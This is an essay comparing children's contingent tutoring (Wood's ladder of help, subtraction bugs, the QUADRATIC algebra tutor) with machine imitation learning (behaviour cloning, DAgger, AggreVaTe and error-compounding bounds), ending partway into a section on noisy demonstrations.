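# Correcting a learner's own mistakes versus learning from other people's lessons: contingent tutoring and imitation learning

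## Two ways to learn from mistakes

Contingent tutoring is one-to-one teaching in which the tutor adjusts the help after each attempt, giving more after a failure and less after a success. The idea came out of developmental psychology in the 1970s, from studies of adults helping small children with a puzzle. Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which engineers train a system to copy an expert's actions, usually from recordings. An early landmark came in the late 1980s, when a small neural network at Carnegie Mellon University learned to steer a vehicle from camera images.

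Teachers of people and trainers of machines both have to choose between helping a learner with their own mistakes and having them study a record of someone else getting such help. Using a record takes much less teaching, since one lesson serves any number of learners. The question is what those learners lose by not getting help with their own mistakes. Few authors have compared human tutoring with imitation learning to find out, so the comparison has to be largely reconstructed from two separate literatures.

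### The pyramid and the ladder of help

Wood, Bruner and Ross (1976), in *The role of tutoring in problem solving*, had a tutor teach thirty children aged three to five to build a pyramid from 21 wooden blocks. Each of its five square levels consists of four equal-sized blocks that lock together with pegs and holes. The levels stack in order of size, and a single block goes on top. Wood (1986), in *Aspects of teaching and learning*, explains that there are many ways to get it wrong because any peg fits any hole and any level sits on any other. Four-year-olds cannot build it on their own.

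*Scaffolding Analysis* (Sherin, Reiser and Edelson, 2004) describes the sessions. The child played freely with the blocks for five minutes. The tutor then showed how a pair of blocks goes together, pointed out some important features, and after that helped as little as possible, and only when the child got into difficulty or stopped working. Wood, Bruner and Ross called this scaffolding, meaning support that lets a learner do a task beyond their unaided ability and that the tutor then withdraws. The child works on the real pyramid from the start, and the tutor takes over whichever parts the child cannot yet manage. Many writers link the word to the Soviet psychologist Lev Vygotsky, but, as *The Metaphor of Scaffolding* (Stone, 1998) points out, he never used it. Stone also notes that the metaphor is inexact, because a builder needs the same scaffold again for the next similar house, whereas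 a child should need less support each time.

The 1976 paper contrasted tutoring with imitation early on. Plutynski and Fang (2026), in *Permanent Scaffolding of Social Expertise*, quote its complaint that psychologists who considered the social side of learning at all usually treated it as "an instance of modelling and imitation". The paper still listed demonstration among the things a tutor does, but this demonstration starts from the learner's own attempt. The tutor performs a tidied-up version of what the child has just tried, or seems to have tried, so that the child can copy it.

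Wood sorted the instructions a tutor might give into five levels, according to how much control the tutor takes over the next step. The levels can be applied fairly easily to schoolwork. For example, a pupil might work out 52 − 38 as 26 by taking the smaller digit from the larger in each column. The correct method is to borrow a ten, so that the 5 becomes 4 and the 2 becomes 12, which gives 14. The block examples below are Wood's, and the subtraction examples are adapted from them.

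| Level of help | With the blocks, from Wood | With 52 − 38 = 26 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. General verbal prompt | "Now you make something" | "Have another look at that one" |
| 2. Specific verbal instruction | "Get four big blocks" | "In the units column, which number are you taking away from which?" |
| 3. Indicating the materials | Points to the blocks needed | Points to the 2 and then the 8: "You have two here, and you need to take away eight" |
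| 4. Preparing the next step | Turns the pairs so that hole faces peg | Crosses out the 5, writes 4, turns the 2 into 12 and hands back the pencil |
| 5. Demonstration | Assembles two pairs | Works the whole sum while the pupil watches |

Under the contingent shift rule, the tutor moves up this ladder after a failure, giving more directive help than last time, and down it after a success. Wood and Wood (1999), in *Help seeking, learning and contingent tutoring*, built the rule into a computer tutor for algebra, where a pupil who succeeded after a level 3 hint would next get level 2, and a pupil who asked for further help would get level 4. For human tutors, Wood's 2002 keynote lecture *The Why?* suggests going from a successful level 3 to "Level 1 or Level 2", so the tutor judges how far to move. Wood also calls each move a hypothesis about how much help the learner needs, which the learner's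 next action tests.

With the subtraction pupil, the tutor might start at level 2 by asking which number the pupil is taking away from which. The pupil says two from eight and sees nothing wrong. That counts as a failure, so the tutor moves to level 3 and points at the digits. When that doesn't help, the tutor moves to level 4, marks up the borrowing and hands back the pencil, and the pupil writes 14. On the next sum, 61 − 27, the tutor has to offer less help, perhaps just pointing at the units column. If that is enough, the tutor gives only a spoken hint on the sum after that.

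Real pupils don't always follow the tutor's plan. This pupil might answer the level 2 question by counting up from 38 to 52, which is a correct method but not the one the tutor had in mind. Wood advises following the learner in such cases, unless the pupil needs to learn the skill the tutor was aiming at first. Wood admits that changing one's objective in the middle of an exchange is very hard.

When mothers taught four-year-olds the pyramid, Wood found that the more often a mother kept to the rule, the more of the task her child could do alone afterwards. This is a correlation, and the rule may be easier to keep with a child who learns easily. In experiments, *An Experimental Evaluation of Four Face-to-Face Teaching Strategies* (Wood, Wood and Middleton, 1978) found an advantage for contingent teaching, but *What it takes to tutor* (Smit and colleagues, 2025) did not reproduce it in children's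 independent performance.

### What the recorded lesson leaves alone

The same pupil could instead watch a recorded lesson in which a different pupil has worked out 52 − 38 and got 24. This second pupil did borrow, turning the 2 into 12 and taking away 8, but forgot to reduce the 5. When the teacher asks where the extra ten came from, the second pupil changes the 5 to a 4 and gets 14. The watching pupil is doing what psychologists call vicarious learning, which means learning by watching or reading about someone else's lesson.

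The two pupils are fictional, but both of their errors appear in the catalogue that Brown and VanLehn (1980) drew from the subtraction tests of several thousand pupils. *Repair Theory* gives the examples 81 − 38 = 57 and 62 − 44 = 28. It calls such an error a bug, meaning a precisely defined faulty variant of the correct procedure. Someone who knows a pupil's bug can predict which problems the pupil will get wrong and what the wrong answers will be. Both kinds of error are also common. In the first study of *Identification And Remediation Of Children's Errors In Subtraction*, 56 third-graders solved problems and explained their methods, and those who struggled either borrowed incorrectly or took the smaller digit from the larger.

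Brown and VanLehn trace the two bugs to different gaps. The pupil who writes 26 is missing the borrowing routine. At 2 minus 8, this pupil reaches an impasse, a step that seems impossible, and swaps the digits to get past it. The pupil who writes 24 knows all but one step of the routine and reaches a wrong answer without hitting an impasse. The teacher in the recording therefore starts from a point the first pupil never reaches.

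The recording can still be useful to the first pupil. If it shows all the working, it contains a complete example of borrowing. VanLehn (1985), in *Arithmetic Procedures are Induced from Examples*, argues that pupils learn arithmetic procedures mostly by generalising from the written working they see, while the teacher's explanations mainly guide how they generalise. A sharp pupil could therefore learn borrowing from the recording.

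But nobody tells this pupil that taking 2 from 8 was the mistake, and nobody finds out whether the pupil has noticed. The correction in the film concerns the tens column, so a pupil who learned only that correction would now change the 5 to a 4, still take 2 from 8, and write 16. Brown and VanLehn's list of observed bugs includes this error, in which pupils borrow and then subtract the smaller digit from the larger anyway. A contingent tutor would see the 16 and respond to it, which the teacher in the recording cannot do.

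Pupils can generalise from an example they only watch, but VanLehn thinks that most of this learning happens while they are solving problems themselves, often when they get stuck and look for help. VanLehn also notes that bugs are unstable. They come and go over short periods with no teaching in between, sometimes within a single test, and one often replaces another. So even a recording chosen to match a pupil's error may be out of date by the time the pupil watches it. This instability also makes tutoring harder, but a tutor who responds to the step the pupil has just written depends less on an earlier diagnosis.

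### The same contrast in machines

Imitation learning is appealing because people who cannot program a behaviour can often demonstrate it, according to *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues, 2018). An expert performs the task, engineers record the performance, and an algorithm fits a policy to the recordings. A policy is the rule a learner or expert uses to choose an action in each situation. A state is the situation at a given step, including the results of the learner's earlier actions. For the Carnegie Mellon driving network, the camera image stood for the state. For a pupil doing subtraction, the state is the page so far, including crossings-out and half-finished answers, the action is the pupil's next mark, and a bug is a faulty policy.

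The most direct method is behaviour cloning, ordinary supervised training on a fixed set of expert demonstrations. For each recorded state, the system learns to predict the action that the expert took. The expert's actions led to these states, so the demonstrations are off-policy, which means that someone other than the learner produced the situations in them. In on-policy correction, an expert says what to do in situations that the learner's own actions produced. The tutor pointing at the first pupil's units column is giving on-policy correction. The recorded lesson also contains a mistake and a correction, but it is off-policy for that pupil because another pupil wrote the page that the teacher corrects.

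The standard worry about off-policy training is covariate shift, a mismatch between the situations seen in training and those met in use. For example, a system might be trained to imitate a thousand flawless subtractions in which the tens digit is always reduced when ten is added to the units digit. If the system once fails to reduce the tens digit, it faces a page unlike any in its training data and has no example of what an expert would do next, so one mistake can lead to more.

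In text generation, the same mismatch is called exposure bias. A language model produces text one piece at a time, and each piece depends on everything before it. During ordinary training the preceding text is correct, because a person or a better model wrote it, but in use the model continues from its own text, including any errors. A model that mistakenly writes that 2 minus 8 is 6 has to continue from a line that would never appear in a training set of correct solutions.

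Some methods train a learner on situations it reaches itself. The DAgger (Dataset Aggregation) algorithm lets the learner act, asks an expert what to do in the situations the learner reached, and retrains the learner on all the data collected so far. On-policy distillation applies a related idea to language models. A student model trains on its own outputs, and a teacher model scores or corrects each step.

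### Four things inside "contingent"

DAgger shares about half the features of contingent tutoring, because the word "contingent" covers four features that can occur separately. The first is whose mistakes the help addresses. The second is who acts, which is distinct from the first because a pupil could watch a film of their own errors without attempting a problem. The third is whether the amount of help changes with the learner's failures and successes or stays the same. The fourth is whether the help arrives at the moment of difficulty or later, as with corrections on homework returned the next day.

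Wood's own division of contingency only partly overlaps with this one. Both include how the amount of help adapts, which Wood calls instructional contingency, and whether and when to step in, which Wood calls temporal contingency. Wood also includes domain contingency, which concerns what to work on next. Wood does not list whose mistakes and whose actions are involved as separate items, presumably because they hardly vary when a tutor sits beside a child who is building something. They do vary when recordings and training data are used.

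DAgger uses the learner's own mistakes and actions, but it lacks the other features of contingent tutoring. The expert always gives the full correct action, which amounts to staying at level 5 of Wood's ladder, and the learner changes only at the next round of retraining.

The components of human teaching can be separated in similar ways. Wood and Wood's algebra tutor based the amount of help on each pupil's recent history but let the pupils, aged 14 and 15, decide when to get hints, because a program cannot easily tell whether a silent pupil is stuck or thinking. Experimenters can also use a yoked control, a learner who receives exactly what another learner received, whatever they do themselves. If the first pupil were yoked, they would work through the sums alone, and the timing and amount of their hints would depend on another pupil's failures. This matters because an advantage of live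 tutoring over a recording could come from any one of the four components, and a school or laboratory that knew which one could drop the others. Later sections examine each component separately.

People could take three positions on how much the difference matters. The first is that correction must start from the learner's own mistakes, because only the learner's own actions lead to the situations in which that learner needs help. The second is that other people's lessons are enough if they are good and varied enough for the learner to work out the right general procedure. The third is that making one's own attempt matters more than receiving tailored help, so a pupil who has struggled with 52 − 38 may get most of the benefit from an explanation that was not written for that pupil.

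## The case that correction must start from the learner's own mistakes

### Help within reach

Children can use help only when the next step is almost within their reach. Wood took this idea from Vygotsky, who called the gap between what a child can do alone and what they could do after instruction the "zone of proximal development". Children are bored by help with what they can already do and defeated by help with what is far beyond them. The contingent shift rule is a way to keep help between these extremes.

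Wood thinks the zone exists because children can recognise a correct result before they can produce one. In the pyramid studies, three-year-olds who had watched a tutor fit four blocks together tried to make the same shape. If the result looked wrong, they usually took it apart and tried again, but they almost never took apart one that looked right. Wood, Bruner and Ross had already made this a condition of successful scaffolding in 1976, writing that "comprehension of the solution must precede production" (quoted by Stone). A child who can recognise a correct result can judge whether following a hint has worked.

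Partial understanding also gets the child started. Children learned little from tutors who only talked, but they all began by trying to do what the tutor asked. When told to put the four biggest blocks together, they never picked the smallest, and they usually tried to fit pegs into holes. Young children tend to overestimate what they can do. Wood sees this as useful because it leads them to make attempts that fail in relevant ways, which a tutor can then help with.

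Some of that help makes sense only at a particular moment. Children often joined two blocks and then tried to add a third, which is extremely difficult because the four blocks go together as two pairs. A tutor could hold the finished pair out of the way while the child built the other. The child then had less to remember and could concentrate on the second pair.

The zone differs from child to child and moves as the child learns, and a tutor can locate it only by offering help and watching what happens. In the 2002 lecture, Wood imagines a perfectly contingent tutor teaching two children, one quick and one struggling. Someone who watched only the tutor could tell which child found the task harder, because the tutor's actions would follow the child's difficulties. Wood does not discuss recorded lessons, but his thought experiment implies that many of the hints in a film of the quick child's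 lesson would be of little use to the struggling child, because they were pitched for the quick child and given where that child got stuck.

Wood accepts that people can also learn without contingent tutoring. Some children in the early studies made extraordinary progress with tutoring that was far from contingent, and Wood remarks that a species that lives by collaboration would be too fragile if its young needed near-perfect tutors. Contingency becomes important when the learner is struggling, so tutoring theory's claim is strongest for difficult material. This is why Wood and Wood chose algebra to test it.

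### QUADRATIC

Wood and Wood's algebra tutor, QUADRATIC, uses areas to teach pupils to expand (x + n)² into x² + 2nx + n². A square with sides of length x + n divides into a square of area x², two strips of area nx each, and a corner square of area n². Pupils build the figure on the screen and match its parts to the terms of the equation.

To apply the contingent shift rule, Wood and Wood's program had to track only the level of the last hint and whether the pupil's next action succeeded. The program automatically tells pupils whether each action was right, which counts as the lowest level of help, and they have to ask for anything more. It contains no model of why a pupil went wrong. According to Wood, commercial tutoring programs of the time stepped in after a fixed interval or number of attempts, and their help hardly ever depended on how the pupil had responded to earlier help.

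Forty-two pupils used QUADRATIC for two sessions of 30 to 50 minutes, a day apart. Wood and Wood divided them by their scores on an earlier algebra test. Among the 20 weaker pupils, those who tended to ask for help instead of risking an error learned more, with a correlation of 0.52 after allowing for differences in prior knowledge. Those who made more errors learned less, with a correlation of −0.51. Neither relation held among the 22 stronger pupils. The weaker pupils made twice as many errors as the stronger ones but asked for help after only 11% of them. Stronger pupils who had uncorrected errors to deal with asked for help after 27%. After asking for help, pupils in both groups succeeded on their next action about 60% of the time.

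These results fit the idea that a struggling learner needs help at the point of difficulty, but they are correlations. All 42 pupils also used the same contingent program, so the study cannot show whether hints that were not based on their history would have worked just as well.

One pupil's record complicates the claim that correction must start from a mistake. Hazel, who was in the weaker group, asked for help continually, even on the simplest tasks, and made only one slip. She also made one of the largest gains. The program responded to where she was in her own solution, whether or not she had made a mistake. The claim is easier to defend if it requires help in situations the learner has reached, including those reached without a mistake.

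QUADRATIC set every pupil the same sequence of problems. In DATA, a later arithmetic tutor, Wood's group also fitted the problems to each child, starting with the simplest ones the child found hard. With DATA, low achievers asked for help and corrected themselves as often as high achievers did. Wood had expected low achievers to be worse at managing their own learning, and now suspects that pupils often show this weakness because the problems are too hard for them.

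Errors in QUADRATIC also came in runs. Max, one of the weaker pupils, made 13 in a row, and Wood mentions runs of as many as 30, presumably guesses. These pupils were stuck at one step and kept trying. Machine learning researchers worry about a different kind of run, in which one error takes the learner into an unfamiliar situation and the unfamiliarity causes the next error.

### How a small error rate grows

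*Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) showed that the errors of a system trained by behaviour cloning can grow with the square of the task's length. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2011) restated the result and proposed DAgger as a remedy.

Suppose a task has T steps, and each step receives a penalty between 0 and 1, where 1 might stand for a wrong move. After training on the expert's demonstrations, the learner disagrees with the expert in a fraction ε of the situations that the expert meets. If the learner kept meeting such situations, it would make about Tε mistakes, or about one mistake in 100 steps with an error rate of 1%.

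But the learner's actions affect what it meets next. The worst case works out as follows:

1. Until its first mistake, the learner has done just what the expert would have done. It has therefore met only the kind of situation it trained on, and the error rate ε still applies.
2. With an average chance of at most ε at each step, the chance of a first mistake somewhere in the T steps is at most Tε.
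3. After that mistake, the learner may be in a situation that no demonstration covers. Its training puts no limit on its errors there, so every remaining step could cost the full 1. The total cost can reach T.
4. A chance of at most Tε, multiplied by a cost of at most T, gives T²ε.

If L is the learner's expected total cost and E the expert's, then

L ≤ E + T²ε.

This is a ceiling, and with an error rate of 1% over 100 steps it is not informative: T²ε is 100, and nobody can make more than 100 mistakes in 100 steps. Ross and colleagues also give a formula, which they credit to Kääriäinen, for the expected number of mistakes in a particular kind of sequence:

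T/2 − (1 − (1 − 2ε)^(T+1))/(4ε) + 1/2.

A simple task that fits the formula is to write a row of alternating 0s and 1s by looking at the previous digit and writing the other one. Suppose the learner mistakenly repeats a digit 1% of the time. The row might begin 0, 1, 0, 0, 1, 0, 1. From the repeated 0 onwards, every digit is the opposite of what it should be until the learner slips again, even though the learner follows the rule correctly in between.

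A digit is therefore wrong if the previous digit was right and the learner slips, or if the previous digit was wrong and the learner doesn't slip. The chance of a wrong digit starts at 1% and climbs towards 50%. Over 100 steps, these chances add up to 50 − 21.75 + 0.5, or about 29 expected mistakes. If each slip spoiled only one digit, the expected number would be one.

| Length of row | Expected mistakes if each slip spoils one digit | Expected mistakes when slips carry over | Chance that the last digit is wrong |
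|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 9% |
| 20 | 0.2 | 1.9 | 17% |
| 50 | 0.5 | 9.4 | 32% |
| 100 | 1 | 28.7 | 43% |

Lengthening the row from 10 digits to 20 multiplies the mistakes by about 3.6, close to the factor of four we would see if mistakes grew with the square of the row's length, T. The growth then slows because later slips start to cancel earlier ones. If slips could not be cancelled, the learner would average about 37 wrong digits in a row of 100.

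Compounding errors matter much more in long tasks. A two-digit subtraction takes perhaps six written marks, so a 1% error rate per mark can add at most 0.36 expected mistakes. Compounding is a much bigger problem for a system that steers a vehicle several times a second.

### DAgger line by line

The obvious remedy is to train the learner in the situations that its own actions produce. Ross and Bagnell's simplest method, forward training, does this one step at a time. Engineers train one policy for the first step, let it act, train a second policy on the situations that result, and so on. Each policy therefore trains on the kind of situation it will face in use. But a task of 1,000 steps needs 1,000 policies, and none of them is usable until the last one is ready.

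DAgger produces a single policy for all steps. In plain words, the algorithm runs:

1. Start with an empty dataset.
2. Choose any starting policy for the learner.
3. Repeat lines 4 to 8 for rounds i = 1, 2, and so on up to N.
4. Put the expert and the learner jointly in control. At each step the expert acts with probability βᵢ, and the learner acts the rest of the time.
5. Carry out the task several times in this way and record every situation reached.
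6. For each of these situations, record what the expert would do there, whoever was actually in control.
7. Add these pairs of situation and expert action to the dataset, keeping everything from earlier rounds.
8. Train the learner's next policy on the whole dataset by ordinary supervised learning.
9. After the last round, keep whichever policy performs best in a separate test.

With subtraction, the expert might do all the sums in the first round and the learner might do them in the second. On one page, the learner turns the 2 of 52 into 12 but moves on to the tens column without changing the 5. The expert's answer for that page is to go back and change the 5 to a 4, an example that a set of flawless demonstrations could not contain.

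The parameter β controls how much the expert takes over during data collection. Engineers usually set it to 1 in the first round, so that round is the same as behaviour cloning. In the simplest version it then drops to 0, which Ross and colleagues found often works best. It can also fall gradually, for example from 1 to 0.5 to 0.25. Keeping the expert involved can help because an early policy may make so many mistakes that it fills the dataset with situations a better policy would never reach. The mathematics requires only that the average of β over all rounds shrink towards zero.

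β falls on a schedule fixed in advance, whether the last round went well or badly. This resembles a tutor withdrawing support, except that a tutor following the contingent shift rule would give more help after a failure.

Repeated retraining might not settle on a good policy, because each new policy leads to new situations. Ross and colleagues address this with the theory of online learning, in which a learner must choose a policy before seeing each new batch of data. Under certain conditions, retraining on all the data collected so far is "no regret", meaning that over many rounds the learner's average error approaches that of the best single policy in hindsight. In DAgger, each batch comes from the situations that the current policy reached. Once the expert has stopped taking over, the average error is therefore the average of each policy's error in its own situations, and at least one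 policy in the series must do as well as that average or better.

The number of rounds this takes grows roughly in proportion to T. The proof also requires the loss function to be strongly convex, which is true for the linear models in the 2011 game experiments but generally not for deep neural networks.

### What one mistake costs

A low error rate in the learner's own situations is valuable only if the remaining mistakes are cheap. To measure this, Ross and colleagues suppose that the learner makes one wrong move and the expert then takes over for the rest of the task. They write u for the most that this one move can add to the total cost. Their guarantee is

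L ≤ E + uTε,

where ε is now the learner's error rate in situations that it reaches itself.

The proof imagines a series of handovers. Let H(t) be the expected cost when the learner acts for the first t steps and the expert for the rest. H(0) is then the expert's cost E, and H(T) is the learner's cost L. The difference between them can be written as a sum of small changes:

L − E = [H(1) − H(0)] + [H(2) − H(1)] + … + [H(T) − H(T−1)].

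This is a telescoping sum, so everything between the two ends cancels. Each bracket compares two runs that differ only in who acts at one step. In the bracket for step 40, the learner acts for the first 39 steps of both runs and the expert acts from step 41 onwards. At step 40, the learner acts in one run and the expert in the other. If they would choose the same action, the bracket contributes nothing; otherwise it contributes at most u. Disagreements happen at an average rate of ε over T steps, so the sum is at most uTε.

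Errors do not compound here, because the learner has reached step 40 by its own actions, including any earlier mistakes, and ε already measures how often it goes wrong in such situations. The calculation for behaviour cloning had to assume the worst case because the error rate after the first mistake was unknown.

With an error rate of 1% over 100 steps, the extra cost is at most 1 if u is 1, and at most 5 if u is 5. Each step has a cost of at most 1, so u can never exceed T. If u equals T, then uTε becomes T²ε and the guarantee is no better than the one for behaviour cloning.

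The value of u therefore depends on whether an expert could recover from the learner's mistake. If the expert can return within a few steps to roughly where the task would have been without the mistake, u stays small however long the task is. In the alternating row, an expert who knows the correct sequence can write the right digit immediately after a mistake, so u is 1. If a car has gone over a cliff, nothing the expert does with the controls can help, and u is as large as the number of steps left.

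Ross and colleagues do not discuss teaching children, but the idea applies easily there too. The wooden pyramid is highly recoverable, since a child who joins the wrong blocks can pull them apart again. Subtraction in pencil is also recoverable, since changing one digit can correct the answer. Wood and colleagues therefore studied contingent tutoring on the kind of task where the mathematics favours correcting a learner's own attempts. A pupil cutting cloth or mixing chemicals may not be able to undo a mistake, so a tutor might do better to prevent it.

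### The driving game and Mario

The 2011 experiments used small models and simple games. In Super Tux Kart, a racing game, a linear controller steered a kart around a track floating in space, using images shrunk to 25 by 19 pixels. A human expert supplied the correct steering. Training on more of the expert's laps did not reduce the number of falls, because the laps were nearly all alike and did not show how to recover. With DAgger, the kart stopped falling off after 15 rounds. Falls were recoverable in this game, which puts a fallen kart back in the middle of the track.

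In Super Mario Bros., the cloned controller often got stuck against obstacles. The expert always jumped from a distance, so no demonstration showed what to do right up against one. DAgger's policies got stuck there during training, were given the expert's action for that position, and learned to jump out. They travelled about 3,000 units on stages that averaged a little over 4,200.

The benefit was smaller in a third test, on reading handwritten words letter by letter. Accuracy was 83.6% when the learner was always given the correct previous letter during training, and 85.5% with DAgger. The learner's earlier guesses made up only a small part of its input at each step, because the image of the next letter was the same whatever it had guessed.

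Researchers still use DAgger long after these experiments. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (Santana, 2025) presents it as one of three foundational methods of imitation learning, and researchers have adapted it to language-model agents.

### What the guarantee leaves open

Comparing T²ε with uTε may overstate the advantage of on-policy correction, because ε means different things in the two formulas. For behaviour cloning, it is the error rate in situations the expert encounters, while for DAgger it is the error rate in situations the learner encounters. The second rate may be higher because the learner must learn to recover from mistakes as well as do the task, and a simple model may not have the capacity for both.

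The learner must also be able to tell that something has gone wrong. In the alternating row, a learner that sees only the previous digit cannot use an expert's correction, because a 0 in the right place looks the same as a 0 in the wrong place. If it could also see whether the position was odd or even, the correction would teach it which digit belonged there. Wood's three-year-olds could tell when a block construction didn't match the model.

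DAgger also requires an expert who can answer in any situation the learner reaches. The human expert in the driving game had to give the right steering for about 1,000 images in each of 20 rounds. The Mario expert was a planning program that had full access to the game's internal state and could simulate the consequences of each move exactly. Few human teachers are that patient or can predict consequences that well.

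Another weakness is that DAgger treats all disagreements with the expert as equally bad. Ross and Bagnell (2014), in *Reinforcement and Imitation Learning via Interactive No-Regret Learning*, illustrate this with the example of learning to drive near a cliff. Once the car has gone over the edge, the expert just goes straight, which is very easy to copy. A learner that drives off the cliff at once therefore scores very well on agreement with the expert, because it makes one disastrous mistake and then matches the expert at every later step.

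Their alternative, AggreVaTe, trains the learner on the consequences of actions. The learner performs the task up to a randomly chosen moment and tries some action, and then the expert finishes the task. The algorithm records the total cost from that action onwards and, over many runs, trains the learner to prefer actions with low costs. An action that sends the car over the cliff gets a very high cost, while one that the expert can easily put right gets a low one. DAgger's training ignores these differences in how easily the expert can recover.

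AggreVaTe still scores each action by what the expert could do next, and the learner may not be able to do the same. Ross and Bagnell imagine two roads to a destination, a short one along a narrow ridge and a longer, safe one. The expert drives the ridge quickly and without trouble, so the costs recorded after the expert takes over are lower for the ridge. If no policy available to the learner can stay on the ridge, the learner will take it and eventually fall off, although it could have driven the safe road. In Wood's terms, the ridge is outside the learner's zone. A contingent tutor could notice this from the learner's failures and choose the safe road, but AggreVaTe keeps scoring the ridge by the expert's results, however often the learner falls off.

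## The case that other people's lessons are enough

Contingent tutoring and DAgger both need an expert who stays with the learner. Some educators and machine learning researchers think learners can often do without one if they have good records of other people's work and use them well.

### Overhearing a tutorial

*Learning vicariously in a distributed environment* (Lee, McKendree and colleagues, 1999) introduces vicarious learning with the example of a shy student in an economics tutorial who is stuck on a problem but doesn't like asking questions. The tutor doesn't know that the student misunderstood part of an earlier lecture, but when someone else raises a related point, the tutor's discussion of it helps the shy student realise the mistake and see how to solve the problem.

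An onlooker can learn things from a tutorial that a lecture would leave out. In the dialogues that Lee and colleagues recorded, students ran into difficulties that a tutor might not have foreseen and described them in words that seemed natural to later students. Onlookers also hear how people in the subject argue and ask questions, and they are free to think because nobody is waiting for their answer. Lee and colleagues begin with a line from Maria Edgeworth's 1834 novel *Helen*, about young people who learn most about society as "standers-by", before they become engrossed in their own parts.

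A single dialogue can also serve a large audience. Cox (2007), in *ICT*, gives the example of the radio programme *Gardeners' Question Time*, in which one novice talks to an expert and many gardeners benefit from listening.

Supporters of vicarious learning think that observers need to do more than watch. Chi, Kang and Yaghmourian (2017), in *Why Students Learn More From Dialogue- Than Monologue-Videos*, sort what students do into four modes. Students who only pay attention are passive. Those who copy out a solution or underline a text are active, those who explain something in their own words are constructive, and those who build on each other's ideas in conversation are interactive. Chi and colleagues predict that students learn least in the passive mode and most in the interactive one. They think tutoring works mainly because the student has so many chances to answer, explain and ask,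 and they doubt that it works because tutors tailor their help. Observers can have similar chances if they work through the same problems as the student in the video and discuss them with a partner. Chi had earlier called this the active observing hypothesis, and Chi and Roy (2006), in *Learning from Observing Tutoring Collaboratively*, found support for it by comparing active and passive observers.

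Engagement alone won't help an observer whose difficulty never comes up in the recording. Lee and colleagues expect that another recording will usually cover it, because successive students on a course tend to have similar needs. They propose building a library of useful dialogues, which software would search for the one that best matches a student's approach to a task and the point where the student got stuck. Dineen's *Vicarious learning through capturing task-directed discussions* describes work on indexing dialogues for this purpose. Lee and colleagues don't want to replace live teaching, since students also need to take part in discussions and expose their own half-formed ideas.

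### Why errors need not grow with the square of the task

In machine learning, the main argument against relying on recorded demonstrations is the T²ε ceiling on the extra cost of behaviour cloning, which is the worst case for a given error rate ε. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) instead studied how well a learner performs after a given number of demonstrations. They found that under some common conditions, long tasks need not be harder to learn from demonstrations than short ones.

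As a simplified example, suppose a learner has 1,000 candidate policies, including the expert's, and picks one that agrees with the expert at every step of 1,000 demonstrations. Call a policy bad if it would depart from the expert at least once in more than 1% of tasks.

1. A bad policy has less than a 99% chance of agreeing with any one complete demonstration.
2. Its chance of agreeing with all 1,000 is therefore less than 0.99 multiplied by itself 1,000 times, or about 0.004%.
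3. There are at most 999 bad policies, so the chance that any of them gets through is about 4% at most.

We can therefore be about 96% confident that the learner's policy matches the expert's from start to finish in at least 99% of tasks. The calculation doesn't depend on the number of steps in a task.

This covers the learner's own attempts as well as the expert's, because the two meet the same situations until the first departure. The chance of at least one departure is therefore the same whoever is in control. If p is this chance, and R is the most that the total cost of a task can vary, then

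L ≤ E + Rp,

where L and E are again the expected total costs of the learner and the expert. With p at 1% and 100 steps that can each cost 1, the extra cost is at most 1.

The alternating row of 0s and 1s fits this result. Mistakes accumulated in that example because we assumed the learner would keep slipping. A learner choosing between "repeat the last digit" and "write the other digit" would find the right rule from one demonstration and never slip.

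Foster and colleagues' full result covers learners that assign probabilities to actions. With N candidate policies and n demonstrations, the following holds with probability at least 1 − δ when the expert always does the same thing in the same situation:

L ≤ E + 8R × log(2N/δ)/n.

The result depends on how the learner is trained. Foster and colleagues use the logarithmic loss, which is log(1/q) when the learner gave probability q to the expert's action. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so the learner with the lowest total loss makes the complete demonstrations most probable. Training therefore accounts for whole tasks as well as separate steps. Language models are already trained with this loss.

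The expert's policy must also be among the candidates, and the total penalty must have a limit, R. If a subtraction is marked only right or wrong as a whole, R is 1 and length makes no difference. If every step can add a penalty of 1, R equals T, and the extra penalty grows in proportion to the task's length, as it does with DAgger when mistakes are easy to recover from. The learner should also use the same policy, or closely related ones, throughout the task. If it had to learn an unrelated policy for each step, log N would grow with T and live correction could do better. Foster and colleagues note that nearly all practical systems share one policy across steps.

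They also proved that, under these conditions, no interactive method can do better in general. To see why, suppose one task in 1,000 starts in an unusual situation and the learner trains on 1,000 tasks. There is more than a one-in-three chance that the situation never comes up, in which case the learner would have no occasion to ask a live expert about it, even though the expert would know what to do.

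In Foster and colleagues' experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, clones trained on the same number of demonstrations did no worse on longer tasks. Results for text generation were similar but less clear.

### When the learner cannot copy the expert

Many learners cannot copy the expert exactly, however many demonstrations they study, because they may see less than the expert does or be too simple. *Feedback in Imitation Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a self-driving car that learns to repeat its previous action. Repeating the previous action predicts a human driver's behaviour very well, because someone who is braking now was usually braking a moment ago. But if the car brakes once by mistake, it keeps braking.

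Spencer and colleagues divide imitation problems into three regimes, assuming unlimited data:

| Regime | Can the learner copy the expert exactly? | Does the expert visit the situations the learner gets into? | What the learner needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Yes | Not required | Demonstrations |
| Goldilocks | No | Yes, at least occasionally | Demonstrations and a simulator |
| Hard | No | Not all of them | A live expert |

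In the Goldilocks regime, the expert may only rarely visit some of the situations the learner gets into. Spencer and colleagues divide how often the learner is in each situation by how often the expert is, and call the largest such ratio C. If a drone spends 10% of its time close to trees and the expert pilot spends 1%, C is at least 10. Plain cloning then has an extra cost of at most TCuε, where u is again the most that one wrong move can add to the total cost. This bound grows in proportion to T, but it can be large if C is large.

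They propose to reduce it by running the learner in a simulator to see which situations it reaches, then adjusting its training on the old demonstrations to fit those situations. The expert doesn't have to answer any new questions. Lee and colleagues' library would similarly use a student's present difficulty to choose among lessons a tutor has already given to others.

Spencer and colleagues suspect that many real problems are in the Goldilocks regime, but they didn't measure how many. They found that the standard tests of imitation learning were in the easy regime, where plain cloning did very well. Success on those tests is therefore weak evidence that cloning will work for learners that cannot match the expert.

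### Demonstrations that go wrong on purpose

Expert demonstrations can be more useful when they include recoveries from errors. *DART* (Laskey, Lee and colleagues, 2017) adds random disturbances to the expert's controls during a demonstration. For example, if the steering wheel keeps twitching, the driver has to repeatedly bring the car back to the middle of the road, so the recording contains many small recoveries.

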